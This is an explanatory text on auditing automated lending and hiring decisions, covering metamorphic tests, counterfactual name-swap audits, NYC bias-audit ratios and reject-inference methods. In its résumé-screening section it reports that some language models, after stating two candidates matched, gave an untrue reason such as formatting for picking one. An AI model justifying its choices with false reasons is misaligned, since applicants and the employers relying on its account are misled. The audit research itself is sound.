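The lender can run this test on all 10,000 files, including the 6,000 with no outcome. It would expose the fault in the large-loans example, where raising an applicant's income from $60,000 to $120,000 makes her score fall. If the expectation is correct, at least one of the two scores is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. A failure is most serious when the higher income takes the score below the cut-off, because the lender then rejects someone it would have accepted if she earned less. Passing the test shows much less than failing it, since a system that rejects everybody would also pass.

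Metamorphic tests have found real faults. *Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations* reports that Murphy and colleagues used six metamorphic relations to find bugs in three machine learning tools, and that other researchers found faults in Weka, an open-source toolkit. These faults were in the tools themselves, so they are weaker evidence that the tests will catch an absurd pattern that a correctly working program has learned from its data.

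The hard part is choosing the relation. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) says that relations between outputs are usually easier to predict than the outputs themselves, but that finding them takes experienced specialists and a lot of time. Even the income test has traps. If the file also contains the ratio of debts to income, a tester who doubles the income must halve the ratio, or the application will contradict itself. The expectation can be wrong as well. Where applicants state their own incomes and nobody checks, an implausibly high figure for someone's job may be a sign of lying. (Changing an applicant's sex or ethnicity is also a metamorphic test, but it raises difficulties of its own.)

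A lender can instead build the expectation into the model. A monotonicity constraint limits training to models whose score never falls as a chosen input rises, with the other inputs held fixed. The constraint covers every possible application, whereas a metamorphic test covers only the pairs that someone tried. A correctly constrained model can't fail the income test, so the reviewer has to look for problems by training the model with and without the constraint and comparing the two. In the large-loans example, the unconstrained score falls at high incomes, while the constrained score would probably level off. The lender learns from the difference that something in its data contradicts the expectation, but still has to find out what.

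A constraint also doesn't determine the correct size of an effect. If the pneumonia researchers had only prevented asthma from lowering the predicted risk, training would probably have set its effect to zero, and the model would have ignored a condition that doctors regard as a serious danger. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or having experts redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The second option is closer to what doctors believe, but the experts would have to choose the size of the increase by judgment.

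Some real relationships also change direction. In a separate study of hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues found that a few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's predicted risk of returning within 30 days, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits were on dialysis and received regular outpatient care. Requiring predicted risk to always rise with the number of visits would have removed a true pattern.

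### Applicants unlike any the lender has accepted

Someone may pass all these tests and still belong to a group the lender knows nothing about, such as the recent immigrants with short credit histories in the running example. The lender can compare each new file with those of its past borrowers and flag any without a close match as unfamiliar, so that a person can look at the application before the lender rejects it. The system has failed if it gives an unfamiliar applicant an ordinary-looking score and automatically rejects them without warning anyone.

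Checking that each value lies between the highest and lowest on record can miss gaps in the data. The pneumonia data included very low and very high heart rates but none between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded all of those as 0. A reading of 80 would pass this check, even though the model had no examples near it.

Flags can also mislead. An applicant with a rare job title may be unusual in a way unrelated to repayment. A model may also badly misjudge a familiar applicant, as one did with asthma patients even though it had learned from others like them. A flag that goes off too often is of little use. At LendingClub in 2012, where low scorers got no loans, it would have marked about half of all applications. The lender in the running example would have to flag only applicants who were very different from every past borrower, or it would flag all 6,000 applicants it rejected.

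### Rigid filters in hiring

Even software that doesn't learn from data can make absurd rejections. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, describes recruitment software that discards any application with a gap of more than six months in the work history. The filter takes no account of the reason for the gap, which could be a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's illness or a military family's move, and the recruiter never sees the application. In the report's survey, 48% of employers said they filtered candidates for "middle-skills" jobs in this way. A tester could find such a rule by submitting two copies of a well-qualified résumé, identical except for a seven-month gap in one.

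Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. Two other often-cited figures from the report are that 88% of employers said their hiring systems filtered out people who could do high-skills jobs but didn't fit the exact criteria, and 94% said the same for middle-skills jobs. The survey did not measure wrong rejections, and these figures include employers who answered "sometimes", so they don't show how often this happens.

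Some coverage blurred this distinction. HR Brew's *Is your AI application tracking system rejecting talented candidates?* presented the report as suggesting that the software excludes scores of qualified applicants. The report's estimate of 27 million "hidden workers" in the United States comes from a model based on labour statistics, not from a count of people whom software turned away. It includes 17.2 million people who already had part-time jobs.

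### Whether language models supply the missing common sense

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, including plenty about surgeons, asthma and career breaks, so they might avoid these errors. Many employers now use general-purpose models to screen résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could recognise the better of two candidates.

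Such a test needs pairs of résumés for which the right answer is clear. Castleman and colleagues took 186 job advertisements for 25 job titles and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. The models then wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They removed one, two or three of these to make a weaker version, and added the same number of preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. One candidate in each pair therefore had all the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so nobody had to decide whether, for example, a degree was worth more than two years' experience.

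For other pairs, they reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions names, awards or memberships that suggested a different race or sex. The right response to these equal pairs was to abstain. The full set had 2,361 unequal pairs and 4,448 equal ones. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the résumés, in case a model favoured its own writing, but the results showed no consistent favouritism of this kind.

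The table gives results for six of the nine models. Where a cell has a range, the two figures are for résumés written by the two models. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one difference | Chose the better candidate, three differences | Abstained on equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
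| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

Choosing at random would be right half the time on unequal pairs. Abstentions made up 93% of errors for the median model. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. An abstention does little harm if a recruiter then reads both résumés, but the better candidate could lose an interview if the employer's software breaks ties at random.

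A model that always abstained would get every equal pair right and every unequal pair wrong, so the two results have to be read together. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal pairs, but it also abstained on many pairs where one candidate was clearly better. When models did choose between equal candidates, they sometimes wrote that the qualifications matched and then gave an untrue reason for the choice, such as better formatting. When awards or memberships signalled race and sex, models wrongly preferred White men at a rate of 14%, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

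Some of the supposed errors are debatable. In one pair, the added qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. Those models may have been right if the second candidate had the equivalent experience. In another pair, the stronger candidate's only advantage was a sentence claiming technical curiosity and a passion for keeping up with the industry. Six of nine models abstained, and a sensible recruiter might have done the same. Castleman and colleagues checked a sample of pairs by hand, but their known answers still depend on treating every item in the advertisement as a real qualification.

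The models did worse on anonymised résumés from Reddit, edited to create the same kinds of difference. For software jobs, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points, with GPT-5 going from 94% to 87% and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. Rewording the instructions works as a metamorphic test, because it should not change which candidate is better. When a person rephrased them, Gemma 3 12B fell from 96% to 69%, while GPT-5 stayed at 94%.

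This is better than a filter that discards every résumé with a seven-month gap, but it isn't a dependable check. Castleman and colleagues also cite 2025 work by two other groups. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models struggle to abstain from answering unanswerable questions, and Gourabathina and colleagues studied how non-clinical information influences language models' medical decisions. All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Larger and newer models generally did better in the résumé study, and developers have since released stronger ones, so an employer would need to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

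Asking a second language model to check the first may help less than it seems. When Castleman and colleagues didn't allow abstentions, the errors of the three strongest models agreed more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When models could abstain, agreement was below chance. Passing all these tests would show only that a model can compare qualifications on paper, because the study has no data on how any candidate performed in a job.

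## Changing one detail of an application to see whether the decision changes

In a counterfactual audit, an auditor submits two copies of an application that differ in one detail, such as the applicant's surname. If the system accepts one copy and rejects the other, the surname may have caused the difference. This is a metamorphic test in which the decision should stay the same. The auditor only has to compare the two decisions, so the test works for rejected applicants as well as accepted ones.

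### Invented letters to real employers

Researchers tested human employers this way long before they tested software. In a correspondence study, they answer job advertisements with invented applications and vary a detail that suggests, for example, the applicant's race. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in reply to over 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They searched birth records for first names that were much more common among Black Americans than White Americans, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places which race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not associate with the expected race.

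The researchers assigned the remaining names to résumés at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain a gap between the groups. Applicants with White-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with Black-sounding names about 15. A stronger résumé brought nearly 30% more callbacks for White-sounding names, but the gain for Black-sounding names was smaller.

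Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger study of the same kind. It covered about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore sent each employer several different résumés and assigned the names at random so that differences between the résumés would average out. They could measure the average effect of a name, but not show that a particular employer would have called a particular applicant under another name. Duplicates don't affect software that scores each application separately, so an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

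### Building and submitting the pairs

Suppose the lender's score now depends partly on a language model's reading of each applicant's covering letter, and an auditor wants to know whether surnames affect the decision. She takes 1,000 real applications and makes two copies of each, one with a surname common among recent immigrants and one with a surname common among people born in the country.

She first has to check that the surnames suggest what she intends. For a hiring audit, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, checked this by prompting the models themselves to label each invented applicant's race and sex. In most cases, the labels matched the intended race and sex over 90% of the time.

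The rest of the application must not contradict the change. Gaebler and colleagues also replaced pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed mentions of a husband or wife. The auditor should make such edits identical in both copies wherever she can, because any extra difference could also explain the result.

Changing a surname might move a score by a few points, which would alter the decision only for applicants near the cut-off. If the auditor uses only excellent applications, the lender will accept both copies of each one and the audit will find nothing. She should include plenty of files from just above and just below the cut-off, and record the scores as well as the decisions.

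She then submits the copies separately and in random order, so that a change in the system halfway through doesn't affect one surname more than the other. She also submits some files twice unchanged, because many language models generate text partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

### Separating the effect from random variation

Suppose the lender makes the same decision about both copies in 940 of the 1,000 pairs. In the other 60, it rejects only the copy with the immigrant surname 40 times and only the other copy 20 times. The acceptance rate for copies with the immigrant surname is therefore lower by 20 in 1,000, or 2 percentage points.

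McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such an uneven split. It ignores the 940 pairs that agree. If the surname had no effect, each of the other 60 would be equally likely to go either way, so the auditor would expect about 30 in each direction. Writing b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 6.67 about 1% of the time. Gao and colleagues use a more cautious version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 6.02 here. Both versions assume that the pairs are independent, so ten pairs made from one person's application would count as ten pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

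The total of 60 changed decisions means little without knowing how many would change if the surname stayed the same. Suppose the auditor submits the 1,000 files twice, unchanged, and 55 of the decisions differ. The 40–20 split is still evidence that surnames matter, because random variation should not favour either surname. But the auditor can't say that the lender rejected 40 particular people because of their names, since many of those decisions might have changed anyway. To learn about one applicant, she would have to submit both versions of that application many times and compare how often the lender accepted each.

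If each unchanged file gets the same decision every time it is submitted, all 60 differences come from the edit. If those differences split evenly, with 30 in each direction, McNemar's statistic would be zero even though 60 decisions depended on the surname. A low value rules out a large average advantage for one surname, but it doesn't show that the system ignores surnames.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) show how much the repeated submissions, which they call a null counterfactual, can change the interpretation of the results. They had four models score 572 CVs seven times and used the average scores to shortlist five candidates for each of 11 jobs. They then added a line to one CV at a time, giving a name or the candidate's sex, ethnicity or origin, and checked whether candidates on the original shortlist lost their places.

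| Model | Shortlist places that changed when nothing was edited | Shortlisted candidates who lost their place after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

Without the middle column, an auditor might conclude that GPT-6 Luna discriminates severely, when much of the change is random. But the two columns are not quite comparable, because a rerun gave every candidate a new score, while an edit gave a new score only to the edited CV. This could explain why edits seem to have changed GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists less than rerunning it on unchanged CVs did.

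JEV and Laya are decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and don't write text. Laya gave identical scores on every run, but adding almost any line pushed candidates down the ranking, even when the line said that the candidate was male. Resubmitting identical files can't reveal this kind of sensitivity. An auditor should therefore also make some harmless edits, and compare one group's edited CVs with another's instead of with the originals. (Laya was also barely better than chance at recognising suitable candidates, so giving the same answer every time is no sign of quality.)

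Random variation is less of a problem for averages. Gaebler and colleagues report in their supplementary material that a model's rating of the same applicant varied by about half a point on a five-point scale. They could still expect to detect an average difference of a tenth of a point, because random variation largely cancels out over thousands of applications.

### What audits of language models have found

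Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. According to an earlier version of their paper, they made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Gao and colleagues wrote short candidate profiles for 6,006 real job advertisements and made four Black–White pairs for each. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, left out names and varied a section on community activities and interests in 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney.

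| Audit | Size | Answer the model gave | Direction and size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 applicants, eight versions each, 11 models | Rating from 1 to 5 | Slightly higher ratings for women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, equal to a few percentage points in hiring rates |
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 Black–White pairs, 14 models | Yes or no to a telephone interview | One 2023 model favoured White names by 2.12 points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points |
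| Chen and Xiao | 620 résumés, nine models | Score out of 100, among others | Less than 0.13 points between minority and Anglo candidates |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | 572 CVs, four models | Score out of 100 | JEV gave Black names 0.24 points more than White names and Asian names 0.11 points less; no significant differences for the two GPT models |

Other work has found effects in the opposite direction. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about a named person, for example on negotiating the price of a car. The advice was worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women. According to a summary on VoxDev, a development economics website, a 2025 study by An and colleagues used about 361,000 invented résumés and found that models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An audit that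 reported only an average for each race could miss that disadvantage, because a gain for Black women might offset it.

These results may be compatible, because the models had different tasks. A request for advice on buying a car includes no list of qualifications, so the name may affect the response more than it would in a full job application. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the tilt towards women and minorities comes from the later stages of training, in which developers try to correct biases. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, a correction that works for job applications might not work for car prices.

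The results for GPT-3.5 are harder to explain, because two of the hiring audits tested it and found opposite biases. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White and male candidates, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minorities. Gao and colleagues date their version to May 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues used a release from January 2024. Gao and colleagues gave the model a short profile and asked for a one-word answer. Gaebler and colleagues gave it a résumé and an interview transcript, and asked for a written summary followed by ratings. They got much the same result when they left out the transcript or the summary, so neither explains the difference by itself. The model version, the kind of job and the use of ratings remain possible explanations.

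Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, but their panel has only one model from 2023. They also set the models to pick the most likely word every time and assumed the answers had no random variation, without submitting any file twice. Models run on a provider's servers can still vary slightly at that setting. This variation hardly affects the main result for GPT-3.5, which favoured the White name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443, but it makes it impossible to tell in how many of those 1,396 pairs the decision depended on the name.

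The way an auditor asks the question can also create an effect. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, minority candidates seemed to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons, and the gap disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked the first résumé, and had also tended to pick résumés with a completed activities section. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious, but an employer whose software doesn't allow ties might still reproduce it, so an auditor should ask for an answer in the form the employer uses.

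### Errors that leave both copies with the same decision

A counterfactual audit shows that a detail affected a decision, but not whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. Some of the 40 people in the example might have defaulted under any surname, and some of the 20 who did better with the immigrant surname might have been good borrowers. If the lender's rules forbid the use of surnames, a rejection that depends on one is a processing error, but the audit can't determine whether it was also an outcome error.

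The audit also misses errors that affect everyone equally. If the software reads a blank income field as zero, it will reject both copies of the surgeon's application, and the auditor will record matching decisions. In the running example, the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off might be good risks as a group, but changing their surnames would not reveal this.

Passing an audit of names is weak evidence that a system does not discriminate. A system that deletes names before scoring will always pass, but its scores may still depend on other signs of the applicant's background. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns hardly changed how often a model would select applicants from each group, and that the remaining text still allowed accurate guesses about race and sex.

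Chen and Xiao studied these remaining clues. All 620 résumés listed English as the only language, but models identified the candidate's background 75.7% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and between 8.6% and 69% of the time when the clues were faint. An employer can delete a name or a list of languages automatically, but to remove these clues it would have to delete whole passages about volunteering. Guessing a candidate's background correctly doesn't prove that a model uses that guess, though, and the differences in score were tiny. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect on shortlisting.

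### Counterfactual fairness

The similar term "counterfactual fairness", which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, refers to a more demanding comparison. A system is counterfactually fair to an applicant if it would have been equally likely to accept her had she belonged to a different group. For an applicant in group a, and any other group b, this means

P(accepted if in group a | her file, group a) = P(accepted if in group b | her file, group a)

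The left side is the applicant's chance of acceptance as things are. Calculating the right side requires a causal model, a set of assumptions about how belonging to a group affects everything else in the file. If an immigrant applicant had been born in the country, her surname might be different, and so might her schooling, job and length of credit history.

Suppose a lender's cut-off is 600 and an immigrant applicant scores 580, partly because she has only two years of credit history. Changing her surname leaves the score at 580, so the lender passes the audit. But a causal model might imply that she would have had eight years of history if she had been born in the country, which would add 50 points. Under that model, the lender would have accepted her, so its system is not counterfactually fair to her. An analyst who assumed that she would have started borrowing just as late if she had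 been born there would reach the opposite conclusion, and the lender's records can't show which assumption is right.

A lender can fail this standard and still judge risk accurately, because a short credit history may predict more defaults whatever caused it. An auditor who reports that a system is "counterfactually fair" should therefore say whether she edited applications or relied on a causal model, and if she used a model, what she assumed.

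### What comparing selection rates leaves out

Many official audits don't edit applications. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% / 50% = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

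The ratio of two groups' acceptance rates doesn't show whether the tool selected the right people. If a lender accepts 40% of men based on their credit histories and 40% of women by lottery, the ratio is 1. A low ratio is also ambiguous, because the applicants in one group may be better qualified. Comparing the decisions on two copies of an application that differ in only one detail avoids this ambiguity.

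The ratio can also change with the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the original teaching applications, Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to get the top rating of 5 but less likely to get at least a 4, though the estimates were imprecise. For tools that give scores, the New York law requires a count of the people in each group who scored above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few.

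In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find under the law up to November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The data were often poor. An employer can rely on an audit that pools results from other companies using the same tool, and may contribute little or no data of its own. Some auditors used test data in place of real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random number function.

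In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If the example above had another 25 applicants of unknown sex, and they were all women, the tool might have selected none of them or all of them. The women's selection rate would then be between 40/125 and 65/125, and the impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% when the researchers instead assumed that these applicants were distributed like the others.

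Making the rates equal doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used an earlier correspondence study that had sent 40,208 résumés from invented applicants of different ages to 13,371 job openings. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones, although the résumés were comparable. The researchers trained models to imitate these decisions. They also tried a common remedy for bias, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate.

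To judge the result, they compared how often the model selected younger and older applicants among those who should not have got a callback. This requires knowing who deserved a callback, and researchers usually trust the employers' decisions for that. Judged that way, one type of model, a random forest, seemed to have overcorrected and to favour older applicants by 3.1 percentage points.

But those employers had discriminated by age, so their decisions were a poor standard. An example from the paper shows how using that standard hides a disparity. Suppose employers rejected 100 younger and 100 older applicants, and a model selected 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones. The gap is 10 points. Now suppose that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks. The model selected 15 from each of these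 groups. After correction, it wrongly selected 45 of the 120 younger applicants who did not deserve callbacks and 5 of the 80 older ones, a gap of 31 points.

Ordinary hiring records don't show how many decisions to correct, because one age group may be better qualified. In the correspondence study, the researchers who wrote the résumés had made the groups comparable, so the callback rates should have been equal. Sariola and colleagues estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback, then reversed the decisions that seemed to depend most on age until the rates matched. Measured against these corrected decisions, the random forest favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points and a neural network by 9.5 points, even after the remedy had been applied to both. Also training the random forest on corrected decisions reduced its gap to 1.7 points but made it slightly less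 accurate.

The exact figures depend on which decisions the researchers chose to reverse, and they come from one study of four kinds of job. Sariola and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the applicants' quality. The applicants were invented, so nobody could observe how well they would have done the work.

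## Estimating how rejected applicants would have turned out

Counterfactual audits don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Lenders have tried to estimate this since at least the late 1970s. They call it reject inference and use it to train new models, judge how well a model works on all applicants, and find out whether they are turning away profitable groups.

Every method makes up for the missing outcomes with an assumption or with information from outside the lender's records. Two methods can therefore produce very different estimates for the same applicants, so a reviewer needs to know which one the lender used.

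### Assigning outcomes to rejected applicants

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter, which assumes that the lender never rejected anyone who would have repaid. A model trained on these labels mostly learns to predict whom the lender used to reject.

Extrapolation is a more reasonable method. The analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants and uses it to predict each rejected applicant's chance of repaying. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that the pattern above the cut-off continues below it. The earlier sensitivity analysis supposed that 85% of borrowers just above the cut-off repay. Suppose the lender now looks at a narrower band, right at the cut-off, and finds that 82% repaid. At the same rate, 1,640 of the 2,000 applicants just below the cut-off would have repaid. Because 82% is well above the break-even rate of 70%, rejecting them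 looks like a policy error.

These predictions do little to improve the model. If the lender adds the 2,000 applicants to its training data with their predicted outcomes and fits the model again, it will get nearly the same model, because the added outcomes are the model's own predictions. The new model's estimates will also seem more certain than they should, because the predicted outcomes are counted as if they had been observed.

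A variant called hard cut-off turns each predicted probability into a label. If the lender labels everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70% as a repayer, all 2,000 become repayers, even though the predicted probabilities imply 360 defaults among them. Crook and Banasik (2004), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, instead chose the threshold so that the number of predicted defaults among accepted applicants matched the number that had occurred.

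Parcelling allows for rejected applicants being riskier than accepted ones with similar scores. The analyst divides applicants into score bands, finds the default rate among the accepted applicants in each band, and multiplies it by a factor:

assumed default rate = factor × observed default rate

The analyst then labels that share of the band's rejected applicants as defaulters, choosing them at random. The lender in the example has no borrowers below the cut-off, so it has to use the 18% default rate from the band above. Multiplying that rate by the factor of 1.4 gives an assumed default rate of 25.2%, which means 1,496 of the 2,000 applicants (74.8%) are assumed to repay.

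An analyst chose the factor of 1.4 rather than deriving it from the lender's data. *RMT-Net* (2022) likewise describes parcelling as relying on default probabilities that the credit modeller adjusts. With any factor above 1.67, the assumed repayment rate falls below 70% and the rejections no longer look like a policy error. The factor is much like Γ in a sensitivity analysis, but a sensitivity analysis shows the value at which the conclusion changes. Parcelling gives a single answer, which can hide how much depends on the analyst's choice.

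Payment companies face a similar problem. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rates each payment's risk from 1 to 5 and blocks those rated 4 or 5. The company eventually learns about most missed fraud, typically when customers dispute the charge, but it never learns whether a blocked payment was genuine. To decide which payments rated 4 to let through, the system looks at payments rated 3, which went through. It releases a type of payment only if the estimated fraud rate, with an allowance for sampling error, is lower than the share of fraud among the payments the model blocks.

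This is extrapolation across a cut-off, without parcelling's allowance for extra risk. If the ratings are at all accurate, payments rated 4 should include more fraud than payments rated 3. Tan and colleagues say they validated the substitution. They also found that learning from past outcomes increased the value of the fraud caught more than it reduced false alarms. They consider this consistent with the system having real outcomes for missed fraud but only estimates for wrongly blocked payments.

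Self-learning labels rejected applicants in stages. The analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and adds those with the most confident predictions to the training data, labeled with their predicted outcomes. The analyst then refits the model and repeats the process. This assumes that the confident predictions are right, but they can be wrong for people unlike any in the training data, and each round then builds on the previous round's mistakes.

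*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a version designed to limit this damage. It labels only some of the rejected applicants, because the researchers found that labelling all of them made the predictions worse. The method first sets aside the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those who most resemble accepted ones, because they would add little information. A simple logistic regression labels some of the rest, adding more defaulters than repayers on the assumption that the lender's past decisions were better than chance. A more flexible model is then trained on the enlarged data, and the process stops when its estimated performance no longer improves.

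### Giving some borrowers more weight

Reweighting, also known as augmentation, leaves the missing outcomes blank. It makes some borrowers count for more in training, so that together they represent everyone who applied. The analyst estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance and sorts applicants into bands by that chance. If a band has A accepted and R rejected applicants, each accepted applicant in it gets the weight

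weight = (A + R) / A = 1 / P(accepted | band)

In a band with 100 accepted and 300 rejected applicants, each accepted applicant counts four times. This is the same correction as counting each of the 83 randomly chosen patients ten times in the verification bias example. For a lender, the correction assumes that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band would repay at the same rate.

The method also requires overlap. In the running example, every applicant above the cut-off has a weight of 1, so weighting changes nothing. Below the cut-off, A is zero and the weight is undefined. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, find it paradoxical that the method fails when the analyst knows exactly how the lender made its decisions.

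When some low scorers do get loans, a few of them may have to represent thousands of rejected applicants. Banasik and Crook could measure the error this causes because they had data from a British lender that had once accepted almost everyone who applied for one of its products. In one experiment, they treated only the best-scoring fifth of applicants as accepted, which left 1,289 accepted and 5,157 rejected applicants in the training data. Their model of acceptance misclassified 167 of the accepted applicants as rejected, and these 167 had to represent all 5,157 who were rejected. According to the paper's figures, 90% of the 167 repaid, compared with 61% of the rejected applicants.

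Reweighting can do harm even when its assumption holds. If repayment falls steadily with the score, a model can learn the slope best from borrowers with widely spread scores. Giving most of the weight to a few borrowers near the cut-off makes the estimated slope less precise. Banasik and Crook argue that reweighting is worthwhile only if the pattern changes near the cut-off in a way the model would otherwise miss.

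An analyst can also create bias by leaving out information the lender once used. Suppose the old scorecard penalised applicants with a court judgment for debt, but the new model omits judgments. Among applicants with identical inputs to the new model, those with a judgment were more likely to be rejected and probably more likely to default. The accepted applicants are then a poor guide to the rejected ones, however the analyst weights them. For reweighting to work, the new model must include every characteristic that influenced both the old decisions and repayment.

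### Heckman's two-equation model

The economist James Heckman developed a correction in the 1970s for selection that depends on unrecorded information. His model has one equation for acceptance and another for the outcome. With x for the recorded file, they are

accepted if a·x + u > 0

outcome = b·x + v

Here u stands for unrecorded reasons for accepting someone, such as a loan officer's impression, and v for unrecorded influences on the outcome. If officers' impressions are any good, u and v are positively correlated. Among accepted applicants, the average outcome is then

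average outcome = b·x + ρσλ

where ρ is the correlation between u and v, and σ measures how much v varies. The last term, λ, shows how surprising it was that the lender accepted this person. It is φ(a·x) / Φ(a·x), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a·x and Φ is the area to its left. An applicant who had a 90% chance of acceptance has a λ of about 0.2, and one who had a 20% chance has a λ of about 1.4. The lender accepted the second applicant against the odds, so the officer probably knew something good about her. By including λ, the analyst can separate the effect of such knowledge from the effect of the file. (For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, Meng and Schmidt published a related model in 1985, the bivariate probit with sample selection, which estimates both equations together.)

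The method assumes that u and v follow bell-shaped distributions. The lender can't check this assumption for rejected applicants, and without further information the estimates depend heavily on it. The estimates are more reliable if something affects acceptance but not repayment, such as which loan officer happened to read the file.

The correction also requires that acceptance depended partly on unrecorded factors, u. If a computer accepted applicants by applying a fixed rule to recorded information, there are no such factors and the model has nothing to correct. Banasik and Crook conclude that the correction helps only when the lender relied on information that affects repayment but is missing from both equations. In their experiments, the estimated correlation between u and v was between −0.10 and −0.01 and never clearly different from zero. When the lender had accepted a fifth of applicants,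 adding the acceptance equation raised the AUC only from .7842 to .7844.

### Shadow variables

Some statisticians instead use a shadow variable, a recorded characteristic that predicts the outcome but didn't influence the decision. More exactly, among applicants with the same file and the same eventual outcome, the shadow variable must be unrelated to whether the lender accepted them.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. Loan officers accept some of them on instinct, and the lender later learns which of the 1,000 paid their telephone bills on time.

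| Telephone bills | Accepted, repaid | Accepted, defaulted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid on time | 200 | 20 | 280 | 500 |
| Paid late | 100 | 60 | 340 | 500 |

If the bills played no part in the decisions, each accepted repayer represents the same number of repayers in both rows. Call that number m, and let n be the equivalent number for defaulters. Then

200m + 20n = 500

100m + 60n = 500

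The solution is m = 2 and n = 5. The 300 accepted repayers therefore represent 600 people, so 300 of the 620 rejected applicants (48%) would have repaid. This estimate uses the shadow variable to correct for the officers' unrecorded instincts. Extrapolation would have predicted about 79%, the repayment rate among the accepted applicants.

The calculation becomes unstable if the shadow variable predicts repayment only weakly, because the two equations are then nearly the same. In the table, two more accepted defaulters in the first row would lower the estimated number of repayers from 600 to 582. If the first row instead had 155 repayers and 38 defaulters, and the second had 145 and 42, the estimate would still be 600, but the same change would lower it to about 420.

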